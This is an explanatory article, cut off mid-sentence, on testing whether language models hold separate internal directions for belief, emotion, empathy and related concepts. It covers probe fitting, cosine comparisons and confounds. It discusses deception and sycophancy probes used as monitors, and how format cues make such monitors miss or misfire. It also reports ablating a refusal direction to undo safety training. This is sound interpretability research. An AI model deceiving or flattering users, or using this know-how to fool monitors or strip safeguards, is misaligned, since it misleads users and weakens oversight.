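# Can separate social-cognitive directions be found in a language model by comparing fitted probes?

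## What it would mean for social-cognitive directions to be separable

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often look for directions, which are patterns in the numbers that rise and fall with a concept such as sentiment. Researchers have fitted directions for social-cognitive concepts including what another person believes, what that person feels, empathy, whether a robot or an animal has a mind, flattery, and agreement. They then compare the directions, often by measuring the angle between them, to judge whether a model represents the concepts separately. Most of the studies use open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, and their findings apply only to those models.

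In a short story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run. Mia puts them away in a drawer. When Tom gets back, he can't find them, thinks he has lost them, and is upset. This story extends one that *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used to test language models. The original ends with the question of where Tom will look first, and nobody in it is upset.

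A model that answers questions about this story correctly presumably carries some internal trace of both Tom's mistaken belief and his distress. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for each, and the two are nearly at right angles. The model may have one mechanism for beliefs and another for feelings, but the angle alone does not establish this.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. That vector is the activation, and a single position in it is a unit. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream $h_l$ as input and adds its own result:

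$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

What an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A direction is a vector $v$ in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ points in that direction. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) describes as the view that many attributes of meaning and behaviour, such as toxicity, lie along linear directions. The same paper points out that much of the supporting work concerns static or binary features, whereas empathy depends on the conversation around it. It is therefore an open question whether a concept like empathy has a single direction.

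To find a direction, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as stories in which a character holds a false belief and similar stories in which nobody does. They record the model's activations $h$ on each text and fit a linear probe, which consists of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ chosen so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one label and low for the other. The vector $w$ serves as the direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To compare two directions $u$ and $v$, they usually compute the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they point opposite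 ways.

All of this only observes. Two further techniques intervene while the model generates text. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and the researcher looks at how the output changes. Ablation takes the direction away:

$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. This deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction and keeps everything at right angles to it. Researchers also speak of ablation when they silence units, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did by setting selected units to zero. Roughly speaking, steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it.

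### How psychology divides the territory

Most language-model studies define theory of mind as the capacity to infer the mental states of oneself and others. *At the heart of human communication* traces the term to Premack and Woodruff and names the false-belief task, of which Tom's story is an example, as the widely accepted measure in young children. Tsvilodub and colleagues use a scheme of seven aspects: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts and the understanding of non-literal communication. Under this scheme, working out that Tom is upset counts as theory of mind just as much as working out what he thinks about the keys.

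It also falls under what many psychologists call cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy is resonating with the feeling or responding to it, as when a friend winces on Tom's behalf. Psychologists are known to use these terms inconsistently. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of experts from several disciplines to agree on definitions. Of the respondents, 85% supported replacing "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", the panel's general word for attributing mental states. They would keep "empathy" for experiencing another's emotional state while still distinguishing it from one's own. If the panel is right, a "cognitive empathy" direction and a "theory of mind" direction may be partly meant to capture the same thing, and a wide angle between them would need explaining.

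Researchers have only a language model's text to work with, so they have to define affective empathy by what the text expresses. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) explicitly limits its claims to empathy as expressed in text. Using human ratings of supportive replies, it separates Recognition (conveying an understanding of the other person's experience) from Resonance (conveying an emotional reaction to it).

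Mind attribution is a different kind of judgement, namely that an entity has a mind or consciousness at all. The standard questionnaire asks people to rate from 0 to 10, for example, how conscious the average robot is. Some psychologists regard this as theory of mind extended to non-human things. Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* and found little support for it when mind attribution was treated as a personality trait. Among 108 participants in a scanner, a general tendency to attribute minds had no consistent relationship with activity in the brain's theory-of-mind regions. In a second experiment, with 311 participants, attributing minds to the characters in a particular film predicted how well viewers understood those characters, but not how well they answered false-belief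 questions.

For theory of mind and the two kinds of empathy, the best evidence of separate brain systems comes from patients. *Two systems for empathy* (2009) reported a double dissociation, in which damage at one site impairs emotional empathy but spares cognitive empathy, and damage at another site does the reverse. One area in the inferior frontal gyrus was critical for emotional empathy, and two areas further forward were necessary for cognitive empathy. *Theory of Mind and Empathy in Adults With Epilepsy*, a meta-analysis, found that adults with temporal lobe epilepsy were much worse than healthy people at inferring beliefs (a standardized difference of -0.91 over 15 studies) and somewhat less impaired in cognitive empathy (-0.76 over 11), with no clear deficit in affective empathy (-0.16). But the affective figure comes from only three studies, with a confidence interval from -0.49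 to 0.17, so there could easily be a moderate deficit.

There is also substantial evidence against separate cognitive and affective systems. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, review earlier work linking damage to this lower middle part of the frontal lobe with both poor theory of mind and weaker bodily arousal at pictures of people in pain, so the region does not look purely cognitive. Zaki and colleagues (2011) argued that the case for separate systems relied too heavily on tasks designed to isolate them, and that in newer studies the systems activate together and interact. Kranewitter and Schurz (2025), in *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps*, re-analysed earlier imaging studies, grouping the tasks into three kinds: cognitive tasks, including false-belief stories; affective tasks, including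 watching others in pain; and intermediate tasks, which draw on both. The intermediate map shared 1,782 voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) with the cognitive map and 394 with the affective map. Each full map has roughly 5,000 to 6,000 voxels. Judging emotions from a person's situation, as Tom's distress requires, belongs to the intermediate group.

So people show a partial separation, whose extent depends on the task. Language models need not show the same pattern, since, as Tsvilodub and colleagues note, nothing in their architecture enforces a human-like solution. But Zaki and colleagues' criticism of method still applies. A researcher who trains one probe on unemotional puzzles about hidden objects and another on emotional confessions has largely built the separation into the data.

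### Five claims under one word

"Separable" can mean at least five things, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts about Tom's belief and Tom's distress |
|---|---|
| 1. Decodability | One probe can tell false-belief stories from others, and another can tell stories with distress from those without |
| 2. Different angles | The directions of the two probes point clearly different ways |
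| 3. Selective reading | The belief probe is near guessing on distress and the distress probe near guessing on belief, and after erasure of either concept a probe can still read the other |
| 4. Selective control | Steering along the belief direction changes what the model writes about Tom's belief and leaves its account of his feelings as it was |
| 5. Separate modules | Different parts of the model compute the belief and the distress, and removing either part leaves the other working |

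Erasure here means removing from the activations everything a linear probe could use to detect a concept. No claim in the table entails the one below it.

Probes can decode two concepts even if both share a single direction. If the characters who hold false beliefs in the training stories are exactly the ones who are upset, then a direction that predicts one label will predict the other equally well.

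Even when two probes have different directions, one can predict what the other is meant to measure. Suppose the belief probe uses only the first coordinate of the activation and the distress probe only the second. Their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. But if the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 across stories, because people who think they have lost something tend to be upset, then a high score on the belief probe predicts distress quite well. In general, the covariance between the scores of two probes $u$ and $v$ is $u^\top \Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be large even when $u \cdot v$ is zero.

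Two estimated directions for the same concept can also be separated by a wide angle. Jisun estimated a direction for Recognition twice, once from the last token before the model replied and once from the tokens of the replies themselves. The cosine between the two estimates was 0.20, 0.13 and 0.18 in the three models studied, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. The angle reflects where in the exchange Jisun took the measurements, or perhaps noise in the estimates. It cannot reflect a boundary between two facets of empathy, because both estimates were of Recognition.

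Selective reading might hold while selective control fails, because one concept can be an input to the other. For example, Tom is upset because he thinks the keys are lost. A model could represent the belief and the distress distinctly at layer 10 and still use the belief to compute the distress at layer 15, in which case steering the belief would shift the distress too. Chulo and Joshi (2025) report a similar result in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*. They steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, towards better answers on belief questions and raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probe readings for perceiving and valuing emotions rose at the same time, while readings for questioning and convergent thinking fell. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional processing mediates the gain. That conclusion seems too strong, because showing mediation would require blocking the emotional change and seeing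 the gain disappear. The result does show that an intervention aimed at beliefs can also change probe readings for other concepts.

Selective control requires steering to change the direction's own concept and leave the others alone. Leaving the others alone is not enough, because a direction that has no effect does that too. In Jisun's experiments, probes could read Resonance in all three models, but adding the direction raised an automated score of affective empathy by only about 26% of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, and by about 4% in Gemma-2-9b. An absence of side effects in Gemma-2-9b would therefore be very weak evidence of selective control.

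Being able to steer two results separately doesn't show that separate modules produced them, because steering acts on results after the model has computed them. The same units might compute both Tom's belief and his distress and write the two along different directions. Steering either would then leave the other unchanged, but silencing the units would destroy both. Tsvilodub and colleagues ask whether theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning in language are functionally specialized or functionally integrated, and they add that sharing probably comes in degrees. Two separate modules could also write their results along the same direction, in which case the fifth claim would be true and the second false.

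### What depends on the answer

The kind of separability a developer needs depends on how they will use the direction. Suppose they run a flattery probe over live conversations to catch a model that tells people what they want to hear. The monitor will miss cases where the model agrees with a user's false statement if that behaviour runs along another direction that the probe does not pick up. It will raise false alarms if warmth towards a grieving user also scores high. Avoiding both errors requires selective reading, and the cosine between two directions is at best a hint of that. Training or steering a behaviour away requires selective control, because the change could also damage a useful, closely related behaviour.

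Developers make a correction of this sort when they train chatbots not to claim consciousness or feelings, and the worry is that this training also weakens theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this in three open, safety-trained models by ablating the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which roughly undoes the safety training. The models' attribution of mind to chatbots rose by 2.28 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks showed no statistically significant change, although one fell by about 4 points (p = .063), so a modest effect is still possible.

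Safety training's correction also appears to have suppressed views that many people hold and that nobody set out to suppress. With the same refusal direction in place, the models attributed less mind to animals than human respondents did. Removing it raised that attribution by 1.62 points and also raised professed belief in God. However, Kim and colleagues did not steer along a mind-attribution or theory-of-mind direction. Their benchmark results therefore bear on whether this correction spares theory of mind, but leave open whether separate parts of the model compute mind attribution and theory of mind.

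## How a direction is fitted and what else goes into it

To fit a direction for Tom's false belief, a researcher has to choose a formula, a layer, a token position and a set of stories. Each choice can change the direction, so two researchers who study the same concept in the same model may get directions that are far apart. A wide angle between a belief direction and a distress direction may likewise result more from these choices than from the model.

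### Three formulas

Take a set of stories in which a character holds a false belief and a set in which nobody does, and let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average activations of the two sets. The difference in means is

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

This formula has nothing to tune, but it ignores how widely the activations scatter around their averages. Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for the scatter:

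$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each unit varies among stories with the same label and how the units vary together. Multiplying by its inverse lowers the weight on noisy units and uses the correlations between units to cancel noise. If both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no linear probe separates them better.

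A layer has several thousand units, though, and many studies have only a few hundred texts. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the researcher has to add a constant $\gamma$ to its diagonal before inverting it. A larger $\gamma$ weakens the correction, and with a very large $\gamma$ the result points along the difference in means again.

Regularised logistic regression looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

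$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a false-belief story and -1 for any other. The sum grows when the probe gives a story the wrong score or only a weakly correct one. The last term penalises long weight vectors, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. It changes the orientation of $w$ as well as its length. As $\lambda$ grows, $w$ turns towards the difference in means. With a small $\lambda$, plenty of texts and Gaussian classes, it turns towards Fisher's direction. With a small $\lambda$ and fewer texts than units, it turns towards whichever direction leaves the widest gap between the two sets of training stories. "A logistic regression direction" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

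Many researchers also rescale each unit to have a variance of 1 before fitting. The fitted weights then apply to the rescaled units, and dividing each weight by its unit's standard deviation converts it to the original scale. Without this conversion, a cosine between the weights and a difference in means computed on raw activations compares vectors in two different coordinate systems.

### Weights that cancel noise

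Brain researchers encountered the difference between weights and signal before language-model researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors, one that records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, which gives weights of (1, -1). The two weights are equal in size, although the second sensor records no brain signal.

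Their next example is more extreme. The difference in class means is (3, 0), so the classes differ only on the first channel. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, Fisher's formula gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. These weights separate the classes well. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, against 0.83 for the first channel alone. But a surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

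The same thing can happen to the angle between two concepts. Suppose a false belief raises the first of two units by 1 and distress raises the second by 1, so that the mean differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that, among stories with the same labels, both units have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the number of characters in the story. The inverse covariance matrix is then

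$$\Sigma_W^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and Fisher's directions are (1, -0.8) for belief and (-0.8, 1) for distress. The two mean-difference directions have a cosine of 0. The two Fisher directions have a cosine of

$$\frac{-0.8-0.8}{1+0.64}\approx-0.98$$

So with the same model and stories, the concepts look unrelated under one formula and nearly opposite under the other. The second unit predicts much of the noise in the first, and the negative weight cancels some of that noise, which raises the belief probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 if the noise is Gaussian. The negative weight therefore isn't evidence that the model treats belief and distress as opposites. For a correlation $\rho$, the cosine is $-2\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, so even lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.3 leaves a cosine of about -0.55.

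The noise cancelling also has a drawback if the belief probe is used as a monitor. Distress raises the second unit, which has a negative weight, so the probe would score a random calm story above a random upset one about 83% of the time, even when the characters' beliefs are the same. The difference-in-means probe for belief would do so only half the time, as expected by chance.

Haufe and colleagues correct a linear model's weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the data, $a \propto \Sigma_h w$, which produces a pattern that shows where the signal is. Applied to Fisher's direction, this correction gives the difference in means. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it on magnetic recordings of brain activity because raw weights can fall on brain sources that carry no relevant signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) leaves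 the weights unchanged and includes the covariance in the cosine used to compare them, a measure called the Mahalanobis cosine.

The difference in means is the better direction to compare when studying where the model writes a concept, but the probe's weights matter when predicting what a monitor will pick up, because the monitor uses them.

### Five probes for the same behaviour

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) fitted probes in several ways on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three behaviours: deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. For each behaviour they fitted five probes, two by difference in means and three by logistic regression. Some used only the last token of the relevant passage, some averaged over all its tokens, and one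 used attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights are learned during fitting.

The table gives the AUROC of each probe on texts unlike its training texts. The test texts for deception and high stakes come from other datasets. Those for sycophancy come from the same dataset as the training texts but cover a new subject, arithmetic. In the first deception test, the honest and deceptive versions have identical replies from the model and differ only in the instructions before the reply. In the role-play test, the replies differ.

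| Probe | Deception, same reply | Deception, role-play | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference in means, average | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

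No probe performs best in every case, and the choice of tokens often matters more than the formula used to fit the direction. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to where the evidence appears in the text. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends on the whole conversation, so averaging over tokens helps. Their sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly in the final words, so averaging dilutes the difference and using the last token works better.

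The difference between the formulas was much clearer when Bajwa and Poesio steered with the directions. They asked the model whether a transcript was deceptive and measured how far steering moved its answer, on a scale where 1 is the whole gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The averaged versions of both formulas had given probes with a perfect AUROC on texts like the training texts, but a strong push along the difference in means moved the answer by 1.53, while an equally strong push along the logistic direction moved it by only 0.13. A backward push along the logistic direction should have moved the answer towards "honest", but it moved it by 0.37 towards "deceptive".

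This is roughly what we would expect from Haufe and colleagues' argument that weights that partly cancel noise are good for detecting a behaviour but poor for producing it. The results for high stakes followed the same pattern, but for sycophancy the attention-pooled probe steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that averaging had blurred the other two directions they steered with. A high AUROC for two probes is not evidence that their directions are the same.

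For each behaviour, Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, cross-validated on the training texts, which gave layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. This method is sensible for detection but makes angles hard to compare. The model rewrites the residual stream between layers 12 and 19, so the cosine between a deception direction from layer 12 and a sycophancy direction from layer 19 has no clear meaning. To compare angles, researchers should fit both directions at the same layer and preferably report the cosine at every layer.

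Whether two directions look the same or separate can depend on the layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares a direction for agreeing with a user who is wrong with a direction for agreeing with a user who is right. Their cosine similarity is about 0.99 in early layers but falls below 0.2 in middle layers. Someone who looked only at an early layer would report a single agreement direction.

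Token position needs the same care. Bajwa and Poesio left the opening instruction of their deception texts out of the probe's input because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would have given away the label. Jisun's two directions for Recognition came from different tokens and were nearly perpendicular, even though the concept was the same.

### What the texts add

The difference in means is only as clean as the texts behind it. It contains the concept's signal together with everything else that differs on average between the two sets. Format that both sets share does no harm, since the subtraction removes it. The trouble comes when, say, all the empathetic texts are chat messages and all the others are news reports. The direction is then a sum of a concept component $c$ and a format component $f$, where "format" can stand for layout, length, vocabulary or topic. For two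 such directions, with the format components at right angles to the concept components,

$$\cos(c_1+f_1,\,c_2+f_2)=\frac{c_1\cdot c_2+f_1\cdot f_2}{\lVert c_1+f_1\rVert\,\lVert c_2+f_2\rVert}$$

If every component has length 1, each sum has length $\sqrt2$ and the denominator is 2. Suppose two closely related concepts have a true cosine of 0.8, but each dataset adds its own format component, at right angles to the other's. The measured cosine is 0.8/2 = 0.4, so the concepts look only loosely related. If the concepts are instead unrelated, with a true cosine of 0, and both datasets add the same format component, the measured cosine is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The errors are larger when the format components are twice as long as the concept components, with a measured cosine of 0.16 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A confound can therefore make related concepts look separate or unrelated concepts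 look related, and we can't tell from the cosine which has happened.

Real sycophancy probes show signs of such components. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on each of five sycophancy datasets in Llama 3.2-3B and tested it on the others. The datasets fell into two clusters, with probes working well within a cluster and poorly across them. They then restricted the probes to three dimensions derived from separate texts in which the model played characters such as a flatterer or a blunt adviser. Transfer between the clusters improved, while some scores fell where a probe's training and test texts came from the same dataset. Both changes would be expected if the unrestricted probes had relied partly on features peculiar to their own datasets, but they don't rule out that sycophancy comes in two real kinds.

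Rewording the prompt doesn't always matter this much. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on deception probes for Gemma-2-9B built from 16 differently worded prompts, along with some control probes. Their scores fell into five clusters, and correlations within one cluster ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Fitting a direction from several wordings is an easy way to check whether the result depends on the wording.

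### A perfect probe for the wrong thing

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning separately: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from patterns) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). As is common, each kind came from its own benchmark, with 250 problems per kind. The deductive problems were logic questions about a passage, the inductive ones were school science questions, and the abductive ones asked which of two hypotheses best explained a pair of observations.

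Sahoo and colleagues fitted logistic probes to the activation at the last token of the prompt. At layer 32 of 40, the probes identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and the activations formed three well-separated clusters. This looks like strong evidence that the model represents the three kinds separately. They then ran four checks.

- A probe for which benchmark a problem came from was also 100% accurate. It had to be, as the benchmark and the kind of reasoning were the same label under two names.
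- A probe given only the number of answer options, two or four, was 33.3% accurate. Sahoo and colleagues count this as evidence of a format cue, but with three equally common classes it is exactly what guessing gives.
- On the two benchmarks with four options each, the probe remained almost perfect. The number of options therefore cannot account for the whole separation, though differences in vocabulary and subject could.
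- They subtracted from each activation whatever the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's answer could linearly predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%.

The fourth check subtracts what the benchmark predicts, which makes the average activations of the three classes essentially identical. A linear probe then has nothing left to use, so its accuracy had to fall to chance whether the original difference lay in format or in reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues treat this check as their key result, but it does not establish their conclusion that the separation is entirely due to format. They acknowledge in their limitations that the subtraction may remove real signal, and they leave to future work the more informative test of removing only the number of options and the length.

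Their causal test is also weaker than it looks. They steered the model from one kind of reasoning towards another on at most 15 problems it had previously got wrong, and compared the effect with that of 20 random directions of the same length. The fitted direction corrected 40.0% of the answers, and the random ones corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the fitted one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The smallest possible p with 20 random directions is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result could be significant at the 0.05 level only if the fitted direction did better than all of them. A test this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Comparing with random directions is still a good method, because steering in any direction can correct some wrong answers.

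The study establishes that 100% accuracy is not evidence about reasoning when each kind of reasoning comes from a different benchmark. Using puzzles as the examples of beliefs and confessions as the examples of feelings would create the same problem.

### Keeping the format out

The most thorough remedy is a crossed design, which varies one concept at a time and includes every combination. Tom's story needs four versions. In two of them Mia moves the keys while he is out, and in two she leaves them in the bowl. In one of each pair he twists his ankle on the run and comes home upset, and in the other he comes home cheerful. All four stop before he looks for the keys. The belief direction is then an average of two differences:

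$$d_{\text{belief}}=\tfrac12\left[(\mu_{\text{false, upset}}-\mu_{\text{true, upset}})+(\mu_{\text{false, cheerful}}-\mu_{\text{true, cheerful}})\right]$$

Distress occurs equally often on both sides of each subtraction, so it cancels out, as does the shared template. The distress direction comes from the same four stories, with the roles of belief and distress swapped. The researcher can also compare the two bracketed differences. If they point in different directions, the model represents Tom's false belief differently depending on his mood, and a single belief direction is an average of those two differences.

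Crossing belief and emotion removes the link between them. In the original story, Tom is upset because of what he believes, but in the crossed version he is upset because of an accident to his ankle. The design can show whether the model represents belief and emotion differently, but it doesn't test whether the model can infer one from the other, which is a large part of understanding people.

A matched control is less demanding. It pairs each positive text with one that is as similar as possible except for the concept. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception training texts, for example, the same unfinished true statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe uses only the statement. Matching can also apply to the dataset as a whole. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for a direction that distinguishes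 tests from real use, splits the multiple-choice answers evenly between A and B so that the letter cannot serve as a cue.

Even a well-matched pair controls only for the differences its author thought of. Four of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes scored above 0.95 where the instructions distinguished the deceptive texts from the honest ones, but none scored above 0.71 on the role-play texts, where the lie is in the reply. The fitted directions may partly represent having been told to deceive.

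Sycophantic replies repeat the user's claim, so a sycophancy probe might respond to the repetition alone. To discourage this, Bajwa and Poesio included cases where the user was right and the model agreed, which made up 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples. But a probe that detected only agreement would still rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of non-sycophantic replies that disagree and tie with the other 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. The probes in the table scored 0.80 to 0.88 on arithmetic questions. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, a probe that detected only agreement would do about as well. On texts like the training texts, the probes scored 0.93 to 0.98, so there they must have picked up something more. Bajwa and Poesio note that they did not directly test whether each probe separates sycophantic from genuine agreement.

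When the texts already exist and nobody can rewrite them, a researcher can residualise. This means describing each text by surface features $t$, such as its length or how often certain words occur, fitting a linear map $B$ that predicts the activation from those features, and keeping what is left:

$$r = h - Bt$$

The probe is then fitted to $r$ instead of $h$. How informative the result is depends on which features are removed. If too few are removed, some information about format remains. If the features match the label exactly, as the benchmark did for Sahoo and colleagues, removing them also removes the concept. No set of features cleanly separates format from a concept like distress, because words such as "crying" are both a surface feature and a large part of how a text conveys that someone is upset.

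Control labels address another problem: a flexible enough probe can fit almost anything. Sahoo and colleagues credit Hewitt and Liang, along with Benotti and Blackburn, with the warning that accuracy may reflect the complexity of the probe rather than the quality of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper proposed control tasks, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and measures how much better it does on the real ones. Even linear probes need this check when the representation has several thousand dimensions. If there are fewer training texts than dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate those texts perfectly under any labelling, so only its performance on a large enough set of new texts is informative.

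### Fifteen pairs

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) looked for a direction for the willingness to set aside a task to help someone in need. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts set in five game scenarios. In each pair, one text followed an instruction to put human wellbeing first and the other followed an instruction to put efficiency first. Cadile fitted the direction as the difference in means over 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15. At the best layer, it reached an AUROC of 1.00 in Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.996 in a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training.

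As a check, Cadile scored the Phi-3 test texts with 100 random directions. Their mean AUROC was 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A perfect AUROC of 1.0 is therefore only about two standard deviations above chance (z = 2.09), and one random direction in twenty reached about 0.86 or higher.

The mean AUROC of 0.50 follows from symmetry, since for every random direction with an AUROC of 0.8, the opposite direction has 0.2. It is therefore not evidence that random directions fail to separate the two classes. The standard deviation of 0.24 is more informative. If the classes did not really differ, it would be about 0.11 with 15 texts in each class and about 0.02 with 500. The small test set therefore explains some of the spread, but probably not most of it. The main reason is probably that the two kinds of text differ in so many ways that a random direction often separates them to some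 degree. If so, a perfect AUROC is weak evidence that the fitted direction represents empathy in particular.

Cadile ruled out the crudest cue by removing 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts, which left the AUROC in Phi-3 at 1.00. But texts written to put efficiency first differ from the others in more than vocabulary. Cadile suggests that the probe may measure an absence of task focus instead of the presence of empathy, because even the empathetic texts in a further test had negative scores. The negative scores do not support this, since a score along a difference in means has no natural zero and its sign is therefore not meaningful. The suspicion is still reasonable, because every text in the design that is higher in empathy is also lower in task focus. A test set that also included texts high in both and texts low in both could distinguish the two explanations.

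The perfect scores are also imprecise because the numbers are small. If each of the 15 pairs counts as one trial, a probe that orders all of them correctly could still get up to 18% of such pairs wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. Cadile also picked the best of five layers by its score on these same 15 pairs, which makes a high score more likely, whereas Bajwa and Poesio chose theirs using the training texts. The study's correlation of 0.71 between probe scores and human ratings of empathy is based on 12 texts, with a rough confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.91.

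## How to measure the angle between two directions

Suppose a researcher fits a belief direction and a distress direction at the same layer, on well-matched stories, and gets a cosine of 0.2. The angle is about 78 degrees, and papers often describe such directions as nearly orthogonal. To judge whether 0.2 is small, the researcher needs to know the typical cosine in this model between directions for two unrelated concepts, and between two directions fitted separately for the same concept.

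### Chance

The cosine between two random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. If we rotate the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of $v$, which by symmetry averages 0. The squares of $v$'s coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so the variance of the cosine is $1/d$.

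With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance, or 0.108 in 768 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 is nearly 13 standard deviations above chance. Two directions with that cosine still overlap only slightly, because the fraction of one direction's squared length that lies along the other is the squared cosine, 0.04. Jisun's two estimates of Recognition also overlap slightly, with cosines of 0.13 to 0.20, all roughly 8 or more standard deviations above chance.

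*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies a small puzzle-solving model with 27 million parameters and 512-dimensional activations. It calls cosines of 0.16 to 0.18 "nearly orthogonal", although random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of only 0.035.

A cosine near 0 is also hard to interpret, because it can come from unrelated concepts or from two directions that are mostly estimation noise.

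The figure of $1/\sqrt d$ also assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is wrong for directions fitted to real activations. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) recounts a finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate the cosine. Noise in a difference in means is largest where the activations vary most, so two differences that contain only noise tend to fall in the same few dimensions. Their cosine has a standard deviation of roughly

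$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If all units are uncorrelated and have the same variance, this is $1/\sqrt d$ again. But if ten of the 4,096 units hold half of the total variance in equal shares, it is about 0.16, and a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable.

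A researcher can measure the chance level instead of assuming it by shuffling the labels within each dataset, refitting both directions, recording the cosine, and repeating this a few hundred times. The spread of these cosines is the right comparison for the cosine from the real labels because it comes from the same activations, number of texts and formula.

### A shared offset

Directions are usually differences between averages, and there is a good reason for this. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that generate both text and images. In one of them, UniAR, two random text activations at the middle layers had an average cosine of 0.75. If each activation is a common offset $m$ plus an individual part $e$, and the individual parts are unrelated, the cosine between two activations is

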